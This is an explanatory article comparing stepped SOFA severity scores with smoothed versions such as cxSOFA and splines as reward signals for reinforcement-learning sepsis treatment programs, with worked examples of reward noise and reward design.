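# Clinical severity scores as rewards in reinforcement learning: stepped and smoothed versions compared

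## Severity scores and reinforcement learning: the background

Clinicians calculate a severity score from a patient's measurements, using fixed rules, to express how ill the patient is. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to make a series of decisions from the numerical rewards that follow them. Since 2017, researchers have combined the two in intensive care, training programs to recommend fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis, an infection severe enough to damage the organs. They often reward the program when a severity score falls. The usual score is the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which changes in whole points. Some researchers have since replaced SOFA with a smooth function of the same measurements, and it is not obvious how much this changes the treatments that a program learns to recommend.

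### The SOFA score

A working group of the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine drew up SOFA at a conference in Versailles in 1994 and published it in 1996. The S first stood for "Sepsis-related" but soon became "Sequential", because the score also suits critically ill patients without sepsis. In *The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score*, Moreno, Rhodes and colleagues (2023), who include several of the original developers, explain that the developers saw organ failure as a process and wanted to grade it along a continuum rather than mark it present or absent. They also wanted clinicians to be able to repeat the score at least once a day, using a few measurements that every hospital takes routinely. Their aim was to describe organ function, and they supplied no equation for the risk of death, which other intensive care scores, such as APACHE, are designed to estimate.

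SOFA gives each of six organ systems 0 to 4 points and adds them up, so the total runs from 0 to 24. A higher total is worse.

| Points | Respiratory: PaO₂/FiO₂, mmHg | Coagulation: platelets, ×10³/mm³ | Liver: bilirubin, mg/dL (µmol/L) | Cardiovascular: mean arterial pressure, or drug dose in µg/kg/min | Nervous system: Glasgow Coma Scale | Kidneys: creatinine, mg/dL (µmol/L), or urine output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
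| 0 | > 400 | > 150 | < 1.2 (< 20) | No hypotension | 15 | < 1.2 (< 110) |
| 1 | ≤ 400 | ≤ 150 | 1.2–1.9 (20–32) | Pressure < 70 mmHg | 13–14 | 1.2–1.9 (110–170) |
| 2 | ≤ 300 | ≤ 100 | 2.0–5.9 (33–101) | Any dobutamine, or dopamine up to 5 | 10–12 | 2.0–3.4 (171–299) |
| 3 | ≤ 200 with respiratory support | ≤ 50 | 6.0–11.9 (102–204) | Norepinephrine or epinephrine up to 0.1, or dopamine above 5 | 6–9 | 3.5–4.9 (300–440), or < 500 mL/day |
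| 4 | ≤ 100 with respiratory support | ≤ 20 | > 12.0 (> 204) | Norepinephrine or epinephrine above 0.1, or dopamine above 15 | < 6 | > 5.0 (> 440), or < 200 mL/day |

PaO₂/FiO₂ is the pressure of oxygen in arterial blood divided by the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes, and a low ratio means the lungs are moving oxygen into the blood poorly. Platelets help blood clot. Bilirubin is a waste product that builds up when the liver fails, and creatinine is one that builds up when the kidneys fail. The Glasgow Coma Scale rates consciousness, with 15 as normal. A band is a range of values that all earn the same number of points, and a stepped score is a score built from bands.

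Above 1 point, the cardiovascular column grades treatment, since it scores the drugs doctors give to support the circulation. The developers would have preferred measurements that do not depend on therapy, but Moreno and colleagues concede that this may be impossible for the heart and the lungs. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score*, point out that even a very small norepinephrine infusion, given for an hour, scores 3 points.

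Clinicians traditionally compute SOFA once every 24 hours, using the worst value of each measurement in that period (Lambden, Laterre and colleagues, 2019, *The SOFA score*). A patient whose platelets read 160, 95 and 120 in one day gets 2 points for coagulation because the lowest reading is 95. Because the rule applies to each organ separately, a day's total can combine values recorded many hours apart.

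The table also has small gaps. A bilirubin of exactly 12.0 mg/dL, for example, fits no row. Lambden and colleagues give zero points to a value that fits no row, so a program that followed this rule literally would score a badly failing liver as healthy.

### What SOFA-2 changed

In October 2025, *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) presented the first full revision of SOFA. A panel of 60 specialists proposed new definitions, and the team tested them on records of 3.34 million patient encounters from 1,319 intensive care units in nine countries. The team plotted smooth curves of each measurement against deaths in intensive care and ran a decision-tree algorithm that searches for cut-offs. SOFA-2 is still a stepped score with six organ systems, 0 to 4 points for each and the worst value in 24 hours, but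 the steps are in different places.

| Points | Platelets, SOFA (×10³/mm³) | Platelets, SOFA-2 (×10³/µL, the same unit) | Bilirubin, SOFA, mg/dL (µmol/L) | Bilirubin, SOFA-2, mg/dL (µmol/L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | > 150 | > 150 | < 1.2 (< 20) | ≤ 1.2 (≤ 20.6) |
| 1 | ≤ 150 | ≤ 150 | 1.2–1.9 (20–32) | ≤ 3.0 (≤ 51.3) |
| 2 | ≤ 100 | ≤ 100 | 2.0–5.9 (33–101) | ≤ 6.0 (≤ 102.6) |
| 3 | ≤ 50 | ≤ 80 | 6.0–11.9 (102–204) | ≤ 12.0 (≤ 205) |
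| 4 | ≤ 20 | ≤ 50 | > 12.0 (> 204) | > 12.0 (> 205) |

A platelet count of 45 scores 3 points under SOFA and 4 under SOFA-2, while a bilirubin of 2.5 mg/dL goes from 2 points to 1 point. A curve fitted to the SOFA cut-offs does not fit the SOFA-2 cut-offs.

Among the larger changes, the oxygen cut-offs move to 300, 225, 150 and 75 mmHg. Norepinephrine and epinephrine doses are now added together, and a combined dose of up to 0.2 µg/kg/min scores 2 points instead of the 3 or 4 it scored in SOFA. Dialysis scores 4 points for the kidneys, and drug treatment for delirium scores at least 1 point for the brain. Lobo, Roepke and colleagues (2025) add in *Using the SOFA 2.0 score* that the revision covers newer kinds of breathing support and mechanical support for the circulation. In one American database of 289,000 patients, Ranzani and colleagues found that the total score stayed the same for 49%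 of patients, fell for 40% and rose for 11%. The new score separates survivors from non-survivors only slightly better than the old one.

Ranzani and colleagues set the cut-offs using data from the first day in intensive care, and they say that other cut-offs may suit later days better. This limitation matters a good deal when the score is used as a reward, because a treatment program is given rewards over several days.

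### Treatment as a series of decisions

Suppose a patient with sepsis arrives in intensive care with low blood pressure and a SOFA total of 9. The doctors choose a dose of intravenous fluid and a dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels. Every four hours, they reassess the patient and choose both doses again. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) divides hospital records into four-hour steps like these.

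The state is the information the program has at a given step. In their work it was a list of 48 numbers, including age, blood pressure, laboratory results and the SOFA total. The action is the treatment for the next four hours. They sorted each of the two treatments into five dose levels, from none to the highest quarter of doses, which makes 25 possible actions. The reward is a number that the program receives after the action. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state, and learning means finding a policy that maximizes the total reward over the whole stay.

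Later rewards usually count for a little less. The total that the program maximises, the return, is

R_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and four-hour steps, a reward three days away still keeps about 83% of its value. A program with a much lower γ would favour whatever helps in the next few hours.

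The Q-value of an action in a state, Q(s, a), is the return to expect from taking that action now and following a given policy afterwards. If the later choices are the best available, the Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ × (highest Q-value in the next state) ]

Many programs learn by adjusting their estimates to bring them closer to this equality. Suppose the estimate for "moderate fluid, low-dose vasopressor" at 8 a.m. is 5.0. The recorded reward by noon is 1, and the best action at that point has an estimate of 5.0. The right-hand side is then 1 + 0.99 × 5.0 = 5.95, so the program raises its 8 a.m. estimate part of the way, perhaps to 5.1. It repeats this over a great many recorded steps, and then recommends the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

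The recommended treatment in each state depends only on how the Q-values for that state rank. A new reward can therefore change every Q-value without changing any recommendation. If two doses were nearly tied, though, even a slight change in their Q-values can change which one is recommended.

### Learning from records and judging the result

Researchers cannot let a program try bad doses on patients, so they rely on offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from recorded decisions. The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues built from about 17,000 intensive care admissions and described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). Such records cover only what doctors chose to do. In *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021), Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues warn that a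 program can badly overestimate the return of actions that are rare or absent in the data. They also describe a sepsis program, with a reward that penalised high SOFA scores, that recommended gentler treatment for the sickest patients. Its builders blamed the small number of such patients. Gottesman and colleagues offered another explanation: doctors treat the sickest patients aggressively, and these patients have high scores whatever anyone does, so aggressive treatment looks bad when the records hold no similar untreated patients for comparison.

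Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from data that doctors gathered while following their own decisions. One common method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatment resembles what the new policy would have chosen. For each step, it divides the probability of the recorded action under the new policy by its probability under the doctors' policy, then multiplies these ratios along the patient's stay. A ratio of 1.5 at each of 18 steps gives a weight of nearly 1,500, while a ratio of 0.5 gives a weight close to zero, so a handful of patients can determine the estimate. Other methods learn a model of the returns, which is steadier but may be biased, or combine the two approaches. Using a version of importance sampling, Komorowski and colleagues estimated the value of the AI Clinician's policy at 84.5 and that of the doctors' at 56.9,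 on a scale from −100 to 100. These estimates came from old records, and no patient was treated by the program to produce them. Off-policy evaluation estimates the return in the units of the reward it uses, so the values of two policies under different rewards are not comparable until both policies are scored on a common measure, such as survival.

### Why designers turned to severity scores

The first reward functions for sepsis treatment were based on survival. In *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (May 2017), Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues gave a reward of +15 at the end of the record if the patient survived, −15 if the patient died, and zero at every earlier step. The AI Clinician used the same kind of reward, with +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. Its builders used SOFA to help identify patients with sepsis, but not to calculate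 the reward.

Such a reward gives the program little information. The 2017 data covered 17,898 patients, with up to 72 hours of records each. Divided into four-hour steps, these records contain as many as 322,000 treatment decisions, and fewer than 18,000 of them carry a nonzero reward. Raghu and colleagues noted that this can slow training. When a patient dies on the third day, the program has to work out which of perhaps eighteen decisions, if any, contributed. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and Riachi and colleagues note that all-or-nothing rewards make it worse and increase the amount of data needed.

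The outcome is also a noisy measure of treatment quality. *medR* (2026), a study of reward design for intensive care, notes that a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very ill one may die despite the best. A program that learns only from the outcome will then overrate the poor treatment and underrate the good one. These errors should average out over enough patients, but hospital records are limited, especially for the most severely ill.

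A severity score makes it possible to give a reward at every step. If the total falls from 9 to 7 between 8 a.m. and noon, the program receives a positive reward at noon. In November 2017 Raghu and colleagues added changes in SOFA and in lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, to the reward of plus 15 for survival and minus 15 for death. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2018) kept the same reward. The choice had some clinical precedent. Doctors already tracked the change in SOFA from a baseline, called delta SOFA, and according to Lambden and colleagues the European Medicines Agency accepts a change in the score as a stand-in for efficacy in exploratory sepsis trials.

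Later work has continued to use this design. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) adopted the SOFA and lactate terms to stabilise training, and *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) also builds on them. Rewards for survival alone are also still used. *Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a reward of +1 or −1 at the end and none before it, and *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) treats that kind of reward as a widely used baseline.

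SOFA gives frequent feedback, but it is only a proxy for survival. The policy that lowers SOFA most may not save the most lives, and the developers of SOFA never offered it as a forecast of death. Raghu and colleagues therefore kept the step-by-step rewards small, so that they would not outweigh the reward for survival. The feedback may also be out of date. Under the 24-hour rule, one bad reading at 8 a.m. keeps the score high until the next morning, whatever happens in between. Scoring each four-hour window alone avoids this, but many laboratory values arrive only about once a day, and the program must carry the old value forward until a new one comes.

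### Level, difference and terminal rewards

A designer can turn a score into a reward in more than one way. A level reward is minus the score at each step, so the program loses 9 points for every four-hour step a patient spends at a score of 9. A difference reward is the fall in the score from one step to the next. *TECM* (2025), a study of heparin treatment in surgical sepsis, uses a difference reward, SOFA now minus SOFA at the next step, and introduces a continuous version of the score called cxSOFA. A terminal reward comes only at the end, usually for survival or death, and doesn't need a severity score.

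In one example, two patients start with a severity score of 9, reach 5 after three steps, and survive. The first improves early and the second late. The level reward in this example counts the score at the end of each step.

| | Early improvement: 9, 6, 5, 5 | Late improvement: 9, 9, 9, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Level rewards | −6, −5, −5 (sum −16) | −9, −9, −5 (sum −23) |
| Difference rewards | 3, 1, 0 (sum 4) | 0, 0, 4 (sum 4) |
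| Terminal rewards | 0, 0, +15 (sum 15) | 0, 0, +15 (sum 15) |

Without discounting, the difference rewards always add up to the first score minus the last, regardless of the scores in between. Discounting adds a slight preference for early improvement. At γ = 0.99, the return is 3.99 for the earlier improvement and 3.92 for the later one. Under the level reward, the return depends heavily on the path, because the reward penalizes a step at a high score more than a step at a low one.

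The level reward can score death above survival because a patient who dies stops accumulating penalties. A patient who dies after one step at a score of 12 receives a total reward of −12, which is higher than the total for either survivor in the table. Clinical trials that use SOFA have the same problem. Lambden and colleagues describe how patients who die drop out of the later averages, which can make the group with more deaths look healthier. They suggest giving patients who die the maximum score or an extra penalty. In reinforcement learning, a large negative terminal reward serves the same purpose.

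Many working systems combine these forms. The sepsis reward of November 2017 is mostly a difference reward, with a terminal reward added. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses something closer to a level reward for its simulated sepsis patients, which accumulates continuously from a smooth surrogate of SOFA. Since the cardiovascular part of that surrogate follows the vasopressor dose, the reward depends on the treatment as well as on the patient's condition.

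## What steps in a score do to the reward

Patients with platelet counts of 102 and 149 (×10³/mm³) both get 1 SOFA point for coagulation, while a patient with a count of 99 gets 2. The scores for 99 and 102 differ by a full point even though the counts are almost equal, while the scores for 102 and 149 are the same. *TECM* uses these three counts to explain why it replaces SOFA with a continuous score.

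Laboratory data support the complaint. In *Effect of water intake on routine laboratory test parameters in healthy adults*, Zhai, Yu and colleagues (2026) took five blood samples from each of 38 healthy students over two hours and calculated how much a result must change before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. For platelets, the limits were a fall of about 14% or a rise of about 16%. SOFA adds a point when the platelet count falls from 102 to 99, a 3% change that could easily be chance, but the score stays the same when the count rises from 102 to 149, a 46% change that is almost certainly real.

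### Changes within a band and across a cut-off

Under a difference reward, any jump in the score becomes a jump in the reward. The table shows this for platelets alone, first with SOFA's bands and then with cxSOFA's platelet curve, a fitted cubic polynomial.

| Platelet count, before → after | SOFA points | Reward from SOFA | Reward from cxSOFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 → 149 | 1 → 1 | 0 | +0.94 |
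| 149 → 102 | 1 → 1 | 0 | −0.94 |
| 99 → 102 | 2 → 1 | +1 | +0.05 |
| 55 → 145 | 2 → 1 | +1 | +1.76 |

When a patient's platelet count drops from 149 to 102, they lose nearly a third of their platelets, but the stepped reward is zero. A rise from 99 to 102 earns a full point, and so does a rise from 55 to 145. The stepped reward therefore doesn't distinguish a treatment that preceded the small rise from one that preceded the large rise.

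Some of the missing reward arrives later. Suppose the count climbs from 102 to 149 during the day and reaches 151 the next morning. The point then appears alongside a morning dose that may have contributed little, which brings back the credit assignment problem. If the record ends at 149, the improvement earns no point.

Filling gaps in the records can make the reward's timing worse. *TECM* carries old values forward and draws straight lines between measurements. Suppose a patient has a count of 122 at 8 a.m. and 92 at 8 a.m. the next day. A straight line between them passes 100 shortly after midnight, so the stepped reward is −1 for the dose given between midnight and 4 a.m. and zero for the other five doses, even though nobody measured the count at that hour. The cxSOFA curve would spread a smaller total penalty almost evenly over the six steps, at 0.08 or 0.09 each.

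Other organs have wider bands. Bilirubin can almost double, from 6.0 to 11.9 mg/dL, without changing the SOFA total.

The cardiovascular component differs from the others because the program chooses the dose that determines the points. Raising norepinephrine from 0.10 to 0.11 µg/kg/min adds a point, but raising it from 0.11 to 0.50 adds none. A SOFA-based reward therefore encourages a program to stop at 0.10 but does not penalize further increases once the dose is above that. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* adds a separate penalty for unnecessarily aggressive use of such drugs.

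Zero rewards also cause problems when researchers use the sign of the reward to judge doctors' decisions. *TECM* defines a recorded action as good if its reward is above zero and bad otherwise, but its formula for counting good actions includes rewards of exactly zero. This discrepancy matters little for a score that changes slightly at almost every step. But a patient's SOFA total can stay the same for many steps, and the actions at all of those steps are bad under the definition but good under the formula.

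### Measurement noise near a cut-off

Readings vary even when a patient's condition does not. As an illustration, suppose a patient's true platelet count stays at 102 and the readings scatter around it with a standard deviation of 5, so that about two-thirds of them fall between 97 and 107. About 34% of the readings will then fall below 100 and score 2 points instead of 1. If every step has a fresh reading, two readings in a row land on opposite sides of the cut-off about 45% of the time. Each time, the program receives a reward of +1 or −1 for a patient who has not changed. The standard deviation of the reward is

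√(2 × 0.34 × 0.66) ≈ 0.67

The 2 is there because a difference reward contains the errors of two readings. At a true count of 125, the middle of the band, a reading would have to be off by five standard deviations to reach either cut-off, so the noise in the reward is almost zero.

A smooth curve turns every error in the platelet count into a small error in the score. At a count of 102, the cxSOFA curve falls by about 0.017 points per unit, which gives noise of 0.017 × 5 × √2, or about 0.12. The curve is slightly steeper at 125, where the noise is about 0.14. Smoothing removes most of the noise near the cut-off and adds a little in the middle of the band, where the stepped score had none.

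A standard deviation of 5 is, if anything, too low. Zhai and colleagues put the measurement error of their hospital analyzer at 6.2% for platelets, plus 1.7% for real variation within a person over two hours. They also cite a European database that gives 7.3% for variation within a person, mostly from day to day. But the students they tested had an average count of 241, and the percentages may differ at the low counts common in sepsis. *Hilab system, a new point-of-care hematology analyzer* reports variation of 5.8% for repeatability and 8.9% for reproducibility in a small bedside device, at counts between 90 and 150, which are closer to the range that matters here. At a count of 102, those percentages are about 6 and 9 units.

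| Spread of the readings | True count | Noise in the SOFA reward | Noise in the cxSOFA reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units (illustrative) | 102 | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| 5 units (illustrative) | 125 | almost 0 | 0.14 |
| 8.9% of the count | 102 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| 8.9% of the count | 125 | 0.22 | about 0.3 |

With the larger error, the stepped score is noisy even in the middle of the band. It still has less noise there than the smooth score, but the difference is much smaller.

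Which score is noisier overall depends on the patients' true platelet counts. If these are spread evenly between 100 and 150 and the readings have a standard deviation of 5, the root-mean-square noise is about 0.34 for SOFA and 0.14 for cxSOFA. Both scores fall by about one point across that range, so the two figures can be compared directly. Smoothing therefore reduces the noise on average in this range, although it adds noise for patients whose counts are far from a cut-off.

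Noise also smooths the step when a program averages over many patients, though each patient's reward is still a whole number. With the same standard deviation of 5, a true rise from 98 to 102 adds 0.31 points to the reward on average, because many readings fall on the wrong side of 100 before or after the rise.

False points mostly cancel out over a stay. A patient who loses a point to one low reading gets it back at the next normal one, so without discounting, only the errors in the first and last readings remain in the total. But each false point follows a particular dose. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (2020) compares a short-term reward with one based on the SOFA score at the end of the stay and the hours survived. It notes that short-term rewards are appealing because they make it easier to link rewards with actions. Near a cut-off, however,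 some of those links are due to measurement error.

### The sepsis reward of 2017 and its successors

How much harm the steps do depends on how much the score counts in the whole reward. In the November 2017 design of Raghu and colleagues, the reward for every step before the last is

r = −0.025 × [1 if SOFA is unchanged and above 0, otherwise 0] − 0.125 × (change in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(change in lactate)

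The function tanh is nearly equal to its input when the input is small, and it levels off at 1 and −1. Raghu and colleagues chose it because the largest lactate changes in their data were far bigger than the average change, and they wanted to limit the reward or penalty for any single change to 2.

A one-point rise in SOFA lowers the reward by 0.125. A lactate rise of 1 mmol/L lowers it by 2 × tanh(1), or about 1.5, roughly twelve times as much. A lactate rise of only about 0.06 mmol/L cancels the reward for a one-point fall in SOFA. Even the largest possible fall in SOFA, from 24 to 0, would add only 3. Because the lactate term is already smooth, most of the reward at each time step in this design varies smoothly.

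The first term of the formula is odd because Raghu and colleagues wanted to penalize high SOFA scores, but the penalty of 0.025 is the same for a patient who stays at 1 as for one who stays at 20. The term also makes the effect of the bands slightly worse. If a patient's platelets rise from 102 to 149 and nothing else changes, the reward is −0.025 instead of zero.

This term also complicates smoothing the score. A continuous score almost always changes when there are new measurements, and a change of even 0.001 in either direction would avoid the penalty. Putting cxSOFA into the 2017 formula would therefore nearly remove the penalty as well as smooth the score.

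*Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* copies all three coefficients but uses the formula only for training. It evaluates the resulting policies with a reward of +1 for discharge and −1 for death, so the final measure excludes the SOFA terms. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* includes a SOFA-and-lactate reward among the standard designs it compares with its own. Xu, Perera and colleagues (2025), in *medDreamer*, keep the form of the 2017 reward and describe the weights only as constants that clinicians set in advance. They found lower mortality where the expected return from the doctors' treatment was higher, and took this as validation of the step-by-step rewards. This is weak evidence because the return also includes the reward for survival.

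Other designs give SOFA far more weight. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sets the coefficient for a change in SOFA at −1, eight times the 2017 value, and replaces the penalty for an unchanged score with a reward based on the score itself, −0.1 per point. *TECM* has no lactate term. The table compares the three rewards and also shows the noise from an unchanged platelet count of 102, again with a standard deviation of 5.

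| | Raghu and colleagues | *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies* | *TECM*, with SOFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change term for a one-point rise in SOFA | −0.125 | −1 | −1 |
| SOFA stays at 9 | −0.025 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Lactate rises by 1 mmol/L | −1.5 | −1.5 | no lactate term |
| Survival | +15 | +25 | no separate reward |
| Death | −15 | −25 | −15 |
| Noise from platelet readings near 102 | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

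In the 2017 reward, the platelet noise is small compared with the noise lactate could add. If lactate readings had a standard deviation of 0.1 mmol/L, again an illustrative figure, they would add noise of about 0.28. Smoothing SOFA would change that reward's values only slightly, which would matter mainly where two doses are nearly tied. In *TECM*, every reward except the penalty for death comes from the score, so the steps affect nearly everything the program learns from.

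No clinical theory determines these weights, and smoothing the score does not correct a wrong one. Raghu and colleagues and the 2022 paper both chose theirs after trying several sets of values. Riachi and colleagues consider a plain reward for survival less prone to misspecification than a SOFA-based one, and the eightfold difference between two such similar formulas supports their view.

### The case for keeping the steps

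Clinicians agreed on the SOFA cut-offs and have long experience of what the points mean. A rise of two or more points because of an infection is now part of the definition of sepsis, and Lambden and colleagues put the associated mortality at roughly 10%. They also describe a review of clinical trials in which de Grooth and colleagues inferred that a one-point difference between treatment groups in the change in SOFA would correspond to an odds ratio of 2 for death. Nobody has comparable experience with a fall of 0.3 on a fitted curve. Even *A Unified Benchmark*, which smooths SOFA, cites the score's clinical interpretability as a reason to base the reward on it. This argument is weaker for rewards than for trials, because the clinical evidence concerns changes over days, while a program receives rewards every few hours.

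Stepped scores are also easy to check. *Random Survival Forests for Predicting the Bed Occupancy* (Ruyssinck, van der Herten and colleagues, 2016) lists the rules that a computer at Ghent University Hospital used to calculate SOFA each day. Anyone can find where they differ from the standard table in a few minutes. The Ghent rules give 4 points for a Glasgow Coma Scale score of 6, where the standard table gives 3, and 2 points for a creatinine of 1.9 mg/dL, where the standard table gives 1. They also give 2 points for a platelet count of exactly 100, where the table that Lambden and colleagues print gives 1. Each of these mistakes or disagreements changes the score by a full point, which is a weakness of steps, but they are much easier to spot than a wrong coefficient in a polynomial.

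People don't always apply even simple scoring rules correctly. Lambden and colleagues cite a Finnish study in which only 48% of SOFA totals fully matched an expert assessment, with a mean difference of 0.66 points. The nervous system component was the least reliable, and a short training session improved the results considerably. Automatic calculation avoids errors in reading the table but still relies on someone to assess the patient's consciousness.

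The last advantage of a stepped score is that it stays constant within a band, so it can ignore small changes in the patient as well as laboratory error. In a second experiment, Zhai and colleagues gave 33 students half a liter of water and tested their blood an hour later. Platelet counts had fallen by about 4% on average, which the researchers considered clinically unimportant. At a count of 125, a fall of that size leaves SOFA unchanged and raises cxSOFA by about 0.10 points. At 102, however, the same fall raises SOFA by a full point and cxSOFA by only 0.07.

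Drinking water seems to dilute a healthy person's blood. If intravenous fluid does the same in a sick patient, a smoothed score would slightly penalize the program for giving fluid whenever the platelet count is below about 148. A stepped score would penalize it only when the count is near a cut-off, but the penalty would be many times larger.

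## Ways of turning a stepped score into a smooth one

Smoothing has to start from the patient's measurements, because the SOFA total leaves out their detail. The sample sepsis reward in *medR* rescales the total to run from 0 to 1 and passes it through an exponential decay, set so that the highest total gives about 0.1. The decay function is smooth, but the reward still changes in steps because the total changes only in whole points. A fall from 9 to 8 adds about 0.04 to the reward, and an improvement too small to lower the total adds nothing.

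SOFA is the sum of six organ scores, so a designer can replace each organ's steps with a curve and add the curves. There are several ways to draw the curves, and platelets, with SOFA cut-offs at 150, 100, 50 and 20, are a convenient test case for most of these methods.

### Straight lines between anchor points

An anchor point is a pair of measurement and score through which the designer makes the curve pass. The simplest curve joins neighboring anchor points with straight lines. Between a measurement x₁ with score s₁ and a measurement x₂ with score s₂, the score is

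s₁ + (s₂ − s₁) × (x − x₁) / (x₂ − x₁)

*TECM* replaces SOFA's stepped lung score with a straight line: 4 minus a hundredth of the PaO₂/FiO₂ ratio, with a floor at zero. One line is enough because SOFA's oxygen cut-offs are evenly spaced at 400, 300, 200 and 100 mmHg. A ratio of 250 scores 1.5 on the line and 2 in SOFA. The formula treats ventilated and unventilated patients alike, which drops SOFA's rule that only patients on breathing support can score 3 or 4. A ratio of 150 without support scores 2.5 on the line and 2 in SOFA.

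The difficulty is choosing where to put the anchor points. SOFA gives 2 points to every platelet count from just above 50 up to 100, but a sloping line can equal 2 at only one place in that band. A count of 99 scores 1.02 if the designer puts 2 points at a count of 50 and 1 point at 100, but 2.02 if 2 points is at 100 and 3 points is at 50. Anchoring the middle of each band, with 2 points at 75 and 1 point at 125, gives 1.52.

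A uniform shift in the score does not affect a difference reward, because the shift cancels when one score is subtracted from the next. But moving all six organ scores by half a point changes a level reward by 3 at every step, or 54 over an eighteen-step stay, which is far more than the penalty of 15 that several designs attach to death. In practice the shift can't be quite uniform, since every version has to reach zero for a healthy patient.

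Joining the anchor points with straight lines leaves a kink wherever the slope changes. With scores of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 at platelet counts of 0, 20, 50, 100 and 150, the slope changes from 0.05 points per unit to 0.033 at a count of 20, and then to 0.02 at 50. These kinks don't affect most reinforcement-learning methods, which need only the value of the reward, but they could matter to a method that differentiates the reward itself.

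### Fitted polynomials

For most of the other organs *TECM* uses polynomials. The cxSOFA score for a platelet count x, in thousands per mm³, is

max(0, −1.367 × 10⁻⁶ x³ + 4.075 × 10⁻⁴ x² − 0.0573 x + 4)

The table sets it beside SOFA and the straight lines just described.

| Platelet count | SOFA | Straight lines | cxSOFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 3.00 | 3.01 |
| 50 | 3 | 2.00 | 1.98 |
| 99 | 2 | 1.02 | 0.995 |
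| 102 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.944 |
| 149 | 1 | 0.02 | 0 |

A cubic can change direction twice, so the first thing to check is whether this one does. Its slope at a count of x is

−4.101 × 10⁻⁶ x² + 8.15 × 10⁻⁴ x − 0.0573

This expression is largest at a count of about 99, where it equals −0.017, so it is negative everywhere. The score therefore falls steadily from 4 until it reaches its floor at a count of about 148.5, and any rise in platelets below that level produces a positive reward. The curve is shallowest almost exactly where SOFA drops by a full point.

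The values in the table also show the anchor points used for the fit: 4 at zero, 3 at 20, 2 at 50, 1 at 100 and 0 at 150. As the count rises through each band, the curve starts near the SOFA score and ends about a point below it. A patient with a count of 100 gets 2 points under the SOFA table with "≤" signs and 0.98 from cxSOFA. The anchor points may come from the version of the table in MSD Manuals' *Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score*, which uses "<" signs. Under that version, a count of exactly 100 scores 1 and a count of exactly 50 scores 2, so the curve agrees with SOFA at the cut-offs and is below it everywhere else. Under either version, a patient with a cxSOFA platelet score of 1 is sicker than many patients with a SOFA platelet score of 1.

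For platelets, the polynomial has very little advantage over straight lines with the same anchors. The two never differ by more than about 0.08 points, and the straight lines need no fitting.

The degree of the polynomial also matters. A cubic has four coefficients, so it usually can't pass through all five anchor points exactly. A quartic can, but the quartic through these five turns upward at high platelet counts and gives about 16 points to a patient with a count of 600, which can occur after surgery. A floor at zero doesn't correct this, and a ceiling of 4 would still score the patient as having a severe clotting failure. The cxSOFA cubic avoids the problem because it keeps falling as the count rises. However, the printed cxSOFA polynomial for bilirubin, read in µmol/L, falls over part of the range where it should rise.

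Polynomial coefficients also work only for the unit of measurement they were fitted in. Hospitals report bilirubin in mg/dL or µmol/L, and the value in µmol/L is about 17 times the value in mg/dL. If a program feeds mg/dL values into a quartic fitted in µmol/L, the fourth-power term shrinks by a factor of about 85,000. The same mistake is easier to notice with a stepped score, because nearly every patient falls in the lowest band.

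### Monotone splines

A spline avoids the trouble with high-degree polynomials by fitting a separate cubic between each pair of neighboring anchor points and matching the slopes where the cubics meet. An ordinary cubic spline can still overshoot, but Frederick Fritsch and Ralph Carlson published a method in 1980 that prevents this.

Each piece depends on four numbers: the scores s₁ and s₂ at its two ends, and the slopes m₁ and m₂ there. If h is the distance between the anchor points and t runs from 0 to 1 along it, the score is

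(2t³ − 3t² + 1) s₁ + (t³ − 2t² + t) h m₁ + (3t² − 2t³) s₂ + (t³ − t²) h m₂

Fritsch and Carlson worked out which end slopes keep the piece from changing direction. A simple sufficient rule is that neither end slope has the opposite sign to the straight line between the two anchor points or is more than three times as steep. If the line is flat, both end slopes must be zero. Their method starts with provisional slopes and reduces any that are too steep.

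The rule for flat lines matters for severity scores because they stay at zero throughout the healthy range. If a designer adds an anchor of 0 at a platelet count of 200 and sets the slope at 150 to −0.01, the average of the slopes on either side, the curve dips to −0.07 near a count of 167 and climbs back to zero at 200. A program would then lose reward as a recovering patient's platelets rose between those two counts. Setting the slope at 150 to zero removes the dip.

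The spline also changes the curve below 150, which now levels off as it approaches that count. At a count of 125, it gives about 0.38 points, compared with 0.5 for the straight lines. A rise from 140 to 150 changes the score by 0.07 points instead of 0.2. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a doctor would care about the last ten units.

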